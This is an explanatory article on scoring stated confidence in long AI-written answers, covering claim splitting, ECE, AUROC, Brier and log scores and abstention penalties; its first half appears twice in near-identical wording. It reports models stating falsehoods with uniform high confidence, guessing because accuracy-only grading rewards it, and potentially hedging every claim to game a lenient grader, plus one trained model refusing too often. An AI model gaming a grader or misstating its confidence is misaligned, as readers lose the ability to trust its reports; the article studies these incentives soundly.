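# Scoring claims that state their own confidence in long AI-written answers

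## What does it mean for a claim to carry a calibrated confidence?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs of prose. These can hold dozens of statements of fact, some true and some false, usually all in the same even tone. A reader who wants to act on one of them would like to know how far to trust it. Researchers therefore train models to attach a confidence to what they write, which is a probability that a statement is true, given as a number or in words such as "probably". The training rewards the model according to a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading probabilities that gives the best grade, on average, to the correct probability. But a statement about the past is either true or false, so the "correct probability" for it needs a careful definition.

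In an invented example, someone asks a model for a short biography of a little-known chemist, Karin Ödmark. The model produces three statements: she was born in Uppsala, she took her doctorate in 1924, and she won a national medal for her work on dyes. Suppose their chances of being true are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The statement about the doctorate is either true or false, but a chance of 0.6 means that if you collected many statements the model makes on equally thin evidence, about 60% would be true.

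### From an answer to labelled claims

A claim here is one statement in an answer that someone can check as true or false on its own. The practice of splitting long answers into claims comes from work on measuring errors. *FActScore* (2023) split a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reported the share that a chosen reference source supports. Sentences are too coarse a unit for this because a single sentence can be partly right and partly wrong.

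*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual two-stage procedure. One language model, the decomposer, turns each sentence into claims. A second model, the checker, receives each claim with evidence retrieved for it and labels the claim supported or not supported. A person or an ordinary program can also serve as the checker.

Splitting an answer into claims takes some care. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) instructs its decomposer to produce claims that make sense to someone who hasn't seen the question, so "she took her doctorate in 1924" has to become "Karin Ödmark took her doctorate in 1924". *DecMetrics* (2025) adds a filter for unverifiable text, such as examples and hypotheticals, because counting it as claims would penalise a model unfairly.

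The checker in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only "supported" counts in the claim's favour, so a true claim that the evidence doesn't cover counts the same as a false one. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists assumptions behind this kind of checking, including that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source doesn't contradict itself. If two reference works disagree about the medal, both assumptions fail. The arithmetic below assumes a perfect checker that gives 1 to a true claim and 0 to a false one.

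Confidence can be stated as a number or in words. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains models to end every sentence with a confidence tag from 0 to 10, so the sentence about Uppsala would end in a 9. Tagging sentences avoids having to split them into claims, but a sentence with two claims gets only one number. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the confidence inside the sentence, either as a percentage ("I estimate a 60% chance that she took her doctorate in 1924") or in words ("I am fairly sure that..."). A phrase that lowers the confidence of a claim, such as "possibly", is called a hedge.

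Tags are easy for a program to read, and they leave the prose unchanged. Hedges are closer to how people talk, but someone has to turn them into numbers before scoring, and readers disagree on what number "probably" stands for. That may be why researchers tend to use numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 publications and found that 61% of methods used numbers and only 19% worked the uncertainty fluently into the answer.

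*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explains that the probabilities a language model computes for each next word concern the wording rather than the claim, which makes them hard to use in place of a stated confidence. "Born in Uppsala" and "a native of Uppsala" make the same claim but split the probability between them, so each can get a low probability even when the claim is nearly certain.

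### Calibration, and a forecaster who cheats

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence p that it states, a share p of the claims with that confidence is true. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of claims, not of a single claim. If a model states a confidence of 0.2 that Ödmark's medal is real, and the medal turns out to be real, that doesn't make the 0.2 wrong.

The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts claims into groups by confidence, takes the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and averages the gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

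ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

Suppose the model writes a few more biographies, and ten of its claims come out like this:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.16. With only ten claims, it's hard to say whether that is bad. Exactly 90% of four claims can't be true, and the closest possible result is that all four are. The same calculation for the other rows shows that no set of outcomes could have brought this table's ECE below 0.12, so most of the 0.16 comes from the small sample.

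The ECE also depends on how the claims are grouped. If all ten claims go into one group, the average confidence is 0.64, the share true is 0.60, and the ECE drops to 0.04, because the underconfidence in the middle row cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten groups of equal width and notes that its ECE results are sensitive to that choice.

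A worse problem is that a forecaster can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing between claims. Six of the ten claims are true, and a forecaster who knows only that could state 0.6 for every claim. All ten would then fall into one group, where the average confidence equals the share true, so the ECE would be exactly zero. This forecaster would beat the model in the table on ECE, but its confidences wouldn't help the reader tell the birthplace claim from the medal claim.

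Lin and colleagues tested a trained version of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, on arithmetic and compared it with a forecaster that always states the same confidence. On one of their two test sets, the constant forecaster was better calibrated, with an average gap of 8.5 percentage points against 19.0 for the trained model. They also noted that some smaller models were so weak at arithmetic that stating 0% every time would have looked reasonably calibrated.

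The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one true and one false claim. The true claim has higher confidence in 15 pairs, the two tie in 6, and the false claim has higher confidence in 3, so the AUROC is (15 + 6 ÷ 2) ÷ 24 = 0.75. For the constant forecaster, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

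AUROC has its own blind spot, which is the level of the numbers. Halve every confidence in the table and the order of the claims stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.75, while the ECE doubles to 0.32. A reader needs both properties. (A proper scoring rule responds to both in a single number, which is a large part of its appeal.)

The same distinction shows why one confidence for a whole answer is not enough. For the Ödmark biography, a single number might be the average chance, 0.57, or the chance that all three claims are true, which is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108 if they are independent. The reader can't tell from either number which claim to look up. Someone who applies 0.57 to every claim will waste time checking the birthplace and trust the medal far too much. A whole-answer score is in effect a constant forecaster within each answer, even if it separates good answers from bad ones quite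 well. Zhang and colleagues and Band and colleagues both start from the complaint that most earlier methods produced one score for one short answer and could not treat the many claims in a long one separately.

### How well models do it

Work on getting models to put their confidence into words predates today's chatbots. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that got 4.8% of trivia questions right but answered about 29% of them confidently. They trained a separate predictor of whether an answer was correct and used it to adjust how confidently the chatbot worded its answers. The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, mainly because the adjusted system gave far fewer confident answers on the test questions, 72 compared with the original's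 1,062.

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic examples to state its own confidence, as a percentage or a word. The target for each example was GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. On their other test set, where many questions had several right answers, the trained model beat the constant forecaster, with an average calibration gap of 16.4 points against 31.1.

Current models can do well when asked to state their confidence, at least on some tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked fifteen models 200 four-option questions and graded their stated confidences by the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (lower is better). A person who guesses at random and always says 25% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per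 question. Five of the models did worse than the random guesser.

A good result on one test does not carry over to the next either. In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026), the same Claude model, along with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave its wrong answers an average confidence above 0.91. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In one group of 123 such answers, the average confidence was 98.5 but only 82.9% were right, so the model was something like a constant forecaster whose constant was too high.

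When a model isn't asked for its confidence, its wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) converted the hedges in answers to short factual questions into numbers. With a plain prompt on the SimpleQA dataset, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.50, so its hedges were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.62. Adding an instruction to hedge when uncertain improved Claude's scores to 0.20 and 0.82 but barely changed GPT-5's. Some of Claude's gain in AUROC may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues count as zero confidence for that measure.

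*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. It gave five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with the key name missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging only weakly distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.56). I expect the test conditions made the hedging somewhat worse, because the prompt asked for concise answers and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Tao and colleagues found that more reasoning improved GPT-5's hedges.

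## What does it mean for a claim to carry a calibrated confidence?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question with several paragraphs that can contain dozens of factual statements. Some may be true and others false, but the model usually states them all in the same even tone. Someone who wants to act on one of these statements would like to know how much to trust it, so researchers train models to attach a confidence to what they write. This confidence is a probability that a statement is true, given as a number or in words such as "probably". The training can reward the model using a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading probabilities that gives the best grade, on average, to the correct probability. But a statement about the past is either true or false, so the "correct probability" for it needs a careful definition.

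In an invented example, someone asks a model for a short biography of a little-known chemist, Karin Ödmark. The model states that she was born in Uppsala, took her doctorate in 1924, and won a national medal for her work on dyes. Suppose the chances that these statements are true are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The statement about her doctorate is either true or false, so a chance of 0.6 means that if you collected many statements the model makes on equally thin evidence, about 60 in every 100 would be true.

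### From an answer to labelled claims

A claim here is one statement in an answer that someone can check as true or false on its own. Splitting long answers into claims comes from work on measuring errors. *FActScore* (2023) broke a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reported the share of them that a chosen reference source supports. Sentences are too coarse for this because a single sentence can be partly right and partly wrong.

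*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the usual two-stage procedure. One language model, the decomposer, turns each sentence into a list of claims. A second model, the checker, receives each claim with retrieved evidence and labels the claim supported or not supported. A person or an ordinary program can also do the checker's job.

Splitting an answer into claims takes care. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) instructs its decomposer to produce claims that make sense to someone who hasn't seen the question, so "she took her doctorate in 1924" has to become "Karin Ödmark took her doctorate in 1924". *DecMetrics* (2025) checks for unverifiable text, such as examples and hypotheticals, because counting it as claims could penalise a model unfairly.

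The checker in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. Only the first label counts in the claim's favour, so a true claim that the evidence doesn't cover is treated the same as a false one. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists assumptions behind this kind of checking, including that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Both assumptions may fail if two reference works disagree about the medal. The arithmetic below assumes a perfect checker that gives 1 to a true claim and 0 to a false one.

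Confidence can take several forms. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2025) trains models to end every sentence with a tag from 0 to 10, so the sentence about Uppsala would end in a 9. Tagging whole sentences avoids having to split them into claims, but a sentence with two claims gets only one number. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) puts the confidence inside the sentence, either as a percentage ("I estimate a 60% chance that she took her doctorate in 1924") or in words ("I am fairly sure that..."). A phrase that lowers the confidence of a claim, such as "possibly", is called a hedge.

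Tags are easy for a program to read, and they leave the prose unchanged. Hedges are closer to how people talk, but someone has to turn them into numbers before scoring, and readers disagree on what number "probably" stands for. That may be why research leans towards numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61% of methods in the literature it surveyed used numbers, and only 19% worked the uncertainty fluently into the answer.

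A language model computes a probability for every next word, but *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) explains that these probabilities concern the wording, so they don't directly give the model's confidence in a claim. For example, "born in Uppsala" and "a native of Uppsala" make the same claim but split the probability between them, so each can get a low probability even when the claim is nearly certain.

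### Calibration, and a forecaster who says the same thing every time

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence p that it states, a share p of the claims with that confidence is true. Calibration is therefore a property of a collection of claims, not of a single claim. A stated confidence of 0.2 in Ödmark's medal isn't wrong just because the medal turns out to be real.

A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the claims into groups by confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of true claims, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

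ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

Suppose the model writes a few more biographies, and ten of its claims come out like this:

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.16. With only ten claims, it's hard to say whether that is bad. Four claims can't be exactly 90% true, and the closest possible result is that all four are true. Working through the other rows the same way shows that no set of outcomes could have brought this table's ECE below 0.12, so a score of 0.16 is weak evidence of good or bad calibration.

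The ECE also depends on how the claims are grouped. If all ten claims go into one group, the average confidence is 0.64, the share true is 0.60, and the ECE drops to 0.04, because the underconfidence in the middle row cancels most of the overconfidence in the other two. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten groups of equal width and notes that ECE results are sensitive to that choice.

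A worse problem is that a forecaster can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing between claims. Six of the ten claims are true, so a forecaster who knows only that could state 0.6 for every claim. All ten would fall into one group, and the ECE would be exactly zero because the average confidence equals the share of claims that are true. This forecaster beats the model in the table on ECE, but it doesn't help the reader judge whether the birthplace or the medal is more likely to be correct.

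In an arithmetic experiment by Lin and colleagues, a constant forecaster was better calibrated than a trained version of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, on one of two test sets. Its average calibration gap was 8.5 percentage points, against 19.0 for the trained model. Lin and colleagues also noted that some smaller models were so bad at arithmetic that stating 0% confidence every time would have looked reasonably calibrated.

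The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. The table has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a true and a false claim. The true claim has the higher confidence in 15 pairs, the false claim has it in 3, and 6 are ties, so the AUROC is (15 + 6/2) ÷ 24 = 0.75. For the constant forecaster, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

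AUROC has its own blind spot, which is the level of the numbers. Halve every confidence in the table and the order of the claims stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.75, while the ECE doubles to 0.32. A reader needs both properties. (A proper scoring rule responds to both in a single number, which is a large part of its appeal.)

The same distinction shows why one confidence for a whole answer is not enough. For the Ödmark biography, a single number might be the average chance, 0.57, or the chance that all three claims are true, which is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108 if they are independent. The reader can't tell from either number which claim to look up. Someone who applies 0.57 to every claim will waste time checking the birthplace and trust the medal far too much. A whole-answer score is in effect a constant forecaster within each answer, even if it separates good answers from bad ones quite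 well. Zhang and colleagues and Band and colleagues both make this complaint about methods built for short answers, which can't treat the claims in a long answer separately.

### How well models do it

Attempts to get a model to put its confidence into words predate today's chatbots. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot that answered 4.8% of trivia questions correctly and about 29% confidently. They trained a separate predictor of whether an answer was correct and used it to steer the chatbot's wording. The share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, but the number of confident answers on the test questions fell from 1,062 to 72.

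Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic examples to state its own confidence as a percentage or a word. The target for each example was GPT-3's own success rate on that type of problem. On one of their two test sets, where questions had several right answers, the trained model had an average calibration gap of 16.4 points, compared with 31.1 for a forecaster that always gave the same confidence.

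Recent models can do well when asked to state their confidence as a number, at least on some tests. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave fifteen models 200 four-option questions and graded their confidences by the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (lower is better). A person who guesses at random and always says 25% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the models scored worse than the random guesser.

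A good result on one test also doesn't carry over to the next. In *Cross-Lingual Reusability of LLM Pipelines* (2026), the same Claude model, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave their wrong answers an average confidence above 0.91. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. In one group of 123 such answers, the average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. The model was much like a forecaster that always states the same confidence, and that confidence was too high.

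When a model isn't asked to express its confidence, the wording of its answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) converted the hedges in answers to short factual questions into confidence scores. With a plain prompt on the SimpleQA question set, GPT-5 had an ECE of 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.50, meaning its hedges were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.54 and an AUROC of 0.62. Adding an instruction to hedge when uncertain lowered Claude's ECE to 0.20 and raised its AUROC to 0.82, but barely changed GPT-5's scores. Some of Claude's gain in AUROC may come from refusals, which Tao and colleagues count as zero confidence for that measure.

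More recently, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Wrong with Confidence*. They asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with the key name missing. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so hedging was only a weak sign that an answer was wrong (AUROC 0.56). The setup may have discouraged hedging a little, because the prompt asked for concise answers and the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Tao and colleagues found that more reasoning improved GPT-5's hedges. Both studies also used short answers with one claim to hedge, rather than long answers with many.

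Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* that a model can give different answers when someone repeats a question, and still typically give each one without a hedge, so a missing hedge doesn't show that the answer is settled. This seems to come partly from how developers train chatbots to please people. They often use a reward model, a second model that predicts how human raters would judge an answer. Ulmer and colleagues cite work in which such models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged statements a negative score.

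That kind of training is reinforcement learning. Most work on getting models to state their confidence doesn't use it. Of the publications that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 78% simply prompt the model, and another 14% use supervised finetuning, which is further training on example answers that already express a suitable confidence. Only a few, including one by Band and colleagues, use reinforcement learning with a reward for well-judged confidence. The model being trained is called the policy. It answers a prompt, the answer receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with high rewards more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) does this while limiting how far each update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an adaptation of PPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with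 the rest of the group. DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more likely without computing a reward for each. None of these algorithms determines what should be rewarded. If the reward simply counts true claims, the claim about the medal adds 0.2 to the expected total however the model words it, so the model will keep stating it in Karin Ödmark's biography as confidently as her birthplace.

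## Does a proper scoring rule make hedging costly?

A reward that only counts true claims gives a model no reason to hedge. An obvious fix is to have the grader account for hedges, but the effect depends on how it scores them. Suppose a plain claim in Karin Ödmark's biography earns 1 point if true and loses 1 point if false, and the model adds "possibly" to it. The grader could ignore the word and score the claim as before. It could remove the penalty if the claim is false but still award the point if it is true. Or it could treat "possibly" as a stated confidence of, say, 0.5 and score that number.

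One way to score the number is to give 1 point for a true claim and none for a false one, and then subtract the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A plain claim counts as a confidence of 1, so it still earns 1 point if true and loses 1 if false. The expected points are:

| Claim | Chance | Plain | Hedged, hedge ignored | Hedged, exempt from penalty | Hedged, confidence scored as 0.5 |
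|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Uppsala | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Doctorate in 1924 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| National medal | 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

If the grader ignores hedges, hedging doesn't change the points. If the grader exempts hedged claims from the penalty for being wrong, hedging adds 1 − p to the expected points of a claim whose chance of being true is p. Since 1 − p can't be negative, the model does best to write "possibly" in front of everything, including the birthplace. The reader then sees the same stated confidence on every claim, as with a constant forecaster.

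When the grader scores the confidence, hedging lowers the score by 0.15 points on the birthplace, where the model has good evidence, but raises it by 0.15 on the doctorate and 0.55 on the medal. The model would do better still by stating the chance that each claim is true, which would score 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04.

A grader might also give a hedged claim 0 points whether it is true or false, which treats the hedge as "I don't know". There is a well-developed argument about how to grade that response.

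### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. Saying "I don't know" scores 0, while an answer with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0, so guessing is always better. The argument applies to tests as well as training rewards, because developers use test scores to choose their data and algorithms.

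Two OpenAI models show the effect on the SimpleQA questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. If each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.2. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

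The remedy is a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs L points and "I don't know" scores 0, an answer with chance p of being right has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above 0 exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t, and the penalty that produces it is

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 requires 3, and a threshold of 0.9 requires 9. With a penalty of 3, stating Ödmark's birthplace is worth 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points, while stating the year of her doctorate is worth 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should leave the year out. With a penalty of 1, stating the year is worth 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should include it.

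Exams have long used penalties of this kind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that came before the 2026 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list several examples, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. They propose stating the penalty in the question, as exams do in their instructions, and call this an open rubric.

To test it, Kalai and colleagues ran four models with and without a simple check against hallucination, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the check lowered every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. It also raised all four scores when the graders applied the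 same penalty without telling the models, so the penalty alone is enough to make abstaining worthwhile. Stating the penalty mostly helped the models when they answered without the check. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

Kalai and colleagues raise some of the objections themselves. Users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a test that states a threshold is unlike ordinary use. The scheme also recognises only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it has no category for "I would guess". It fits long answers badly too, because Kalai and colleagues count an answer with any falsehood as an error, though they concede that degrees of error would be more natural. By that definition, the Ödmark biography has a 0.108 chance of being right, and the model should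 refuse to write it at any threshold above 0.108. Grading claim by claim avoids this, but a reader still can't tell a claim that barely passed the threshold from one that is almost certain.

Training on the penalty may be harder than testing with it. In a preliminary experiment in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single 4-billion-parameter model with a random threshold in each prompt and the matching penalty. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when mistakes carried no penalty. Kalai and colleagues prompted larger models without training them, and those models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

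Some developers already use parts of this approach. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's 2026 technical report on the model, for a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but assigns no point values. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the preprint, says hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. None of this shows that either company trains its models with these rewards, since a developer can report one score and train on another.

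### The price of a hedge

Under an abstention penalty, the model can either state a claim or leave it out. A scoring rule also grades claims stated with intermediate confidence. Let p be the chance that a claim is true, q the confidence the model states, and v the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if false.

The Brier score of a single claim is (q − v)², and lower is better. The claim is true with probability p, so the expected score is

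p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on what the model states. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The model therefore gets its best expected score only by stating the true chance, which is what makes the rule strictly proper. Hedging by stating q when the true chance is p worsens the expected score by (p − q)².

The log score is ln q if the claim is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false, and higher is better. Its expected value is

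p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is (p − q) ÷ [q(1 − q)]. It is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the expected score rises until q reaches p and falls from there. The log score is therefore strictly proper too. Stating q in place of p costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

in units called nats, the name for amounts of information measured with natural logarithms.

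| True chance | Stated confidence | Extra cost, Brier | Extra cost, log (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.071 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.624 | 3.186 |

Stating 0.5 for the birthplace, which has a 0.9 chance of being right, worsens the expected score by 0.16 under Brier and about 0.37 nats under the log score, compared with stating 0.9. Stating 0.5 for a claim that really has an even chance adds no penalty. Such a claim gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether it turns out true or false, while a true claim stated at 0.9 gets 0.01. The higher score comes from the claim's uncertainty, and the model can't improve it on average by stating any other probability.

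The Brier and log scores penalize hedging differently. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for understating a confidence of 0.99 as 0.9 is slightly smaller than the penalty for understating 0.6 as 0.5. Under the log score, it is more than three times as large. The log score also penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. A false claim stated with complete certainty gets a log score of minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score is 1.

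The squaring in the Brier score is essential. If the grader used the absolute difference between q and v instead, an honest 0.6 for the doctorate would have an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a stated confidence of 1 would have only 0.40. The model would do best to state 1 whenever the chance was above a half and 0 whenever it was below. A rule can therefore penalize every difference between stated confidence and outcome and still reward exaggeration.

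Statisticians worked out which scoring rules are proper long before anyone trained language models with them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, credit Shuford and colleagues (1966), Savage (1971), Schervish (1989), and Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with characterising the proper rules for two outcomes. Infinitely many rules are proper, and Brier and log are the most common in this literature.

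### From one threshold to all of them

Kalai and colleagues' penalty depends on a threshold. Wu and colleagues show that averaging the penalty over every possible threshold gives the Brier score, which has no threshold.

They start from a version of the penalty that gives 1 point for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The scale is different, but answering still has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. The model states a confidence q instead of deciding whether to answer. Its response counts as an answer if q is at least t and as an abstention if q is lower.

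It helps to picture many readers, each with a different threshold. A reader whose threshold is below q relies on the claim and gets 2v − 1, which is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false. A reader whose threshold is above q disregards the claim and gets 2t − 1. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

∫₀^q (2v − 1) dt + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = q(2v − 1) + (q − q²) = 2qv − q²

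In Wu and colleagues' notation, where p is the stated confidence, this is 2pv − p². Since v is either 0 or 1, v² equals v, and the expression can be rewritten as v − (p − v)². That is one point for a true claim minus the Brier score, the same reward that penalized the hedge in the Ödmark example.

The readers' losses also explain the penalty for hedging. Suppose the model states a confidence of 0.5 in the birthplace when the chance that it is correct is 0.9. Readers with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 would have gained by relying on the claim, but the hedge stops them from doing so. They make up 40% of all readers and lose 0.4 points each on average. Averaged over all readers, the loss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which equals (0.9 − 0.5)².

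The thresholds don't have to be spread evenly. Raising q past a threshold t leads the readers at t to rely on the claim, which is better for them on average only if p is above t. The model should therefore raise q to p and no further, however many readers there are at each threshold. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that any continuous weighting that is positive at every threshold gives a strictly proper rule, provided the total reward stays finite.

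The choice of weights still affects how much a hedge lowers the reward. Wu and colleagues' other weighting, 1 ÷ [t(1 − t)] with the extremes cut off to keep the reward finite, produces a form of the log score. It gives most weight to readers who will rely on almost anything and readers who want near certainty. A small hedge on a nearly certain claim stops some of the second group from relying on it, which is why the log score penalizes that hedge so heavily.

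Tan and colleagues also study a rule that averages the original penalty, t/(1 − t), evenly and without rescaling. A true claim then earns q and a false one earns q + ln(1 − q). The claim about the doctorate has a 0.6 chance of being true. Overstating that confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected score by 0.077 points under this rule, while understating it by 0.2 lowers the score by only 0.038. Under Brier, both errors lower it by 0.04. A strictly proper rule can therefore penalize hedging much less than overconfidence.

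The best report is the same under every strictly proper rule, but a model may not be able to learn it exactly. This asymmetry can then affect which errors the model makes. When Tan and colleagues trained models on reading and mathematics questions, rules that penalized underconfidence more lightly tended to produce less confident models than rules that penalized overconfidence more lightly.

### Why the constant forecaster loses

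The constant forecaster had a perfect expected calibration error but was of no use to the reader. It gets a worse Brier score than a forecaster who can tell which claims are more likely to be true, and a formula named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy gives the difference.

Sort the claims into groups with the same stated confidence. Within a group, let c be that confidence and s the share of claims that are true. By the same algebra as before, the average Brier score in the group is (c − s)² + s(1 − s). Now average over all groups, weighting each by its size, and let m be the share of true claims overall. The average of s(1 − s) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of s between groups, so

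average Brier score = average of (c − s)² − average of (s − m)² + m(1 − m)

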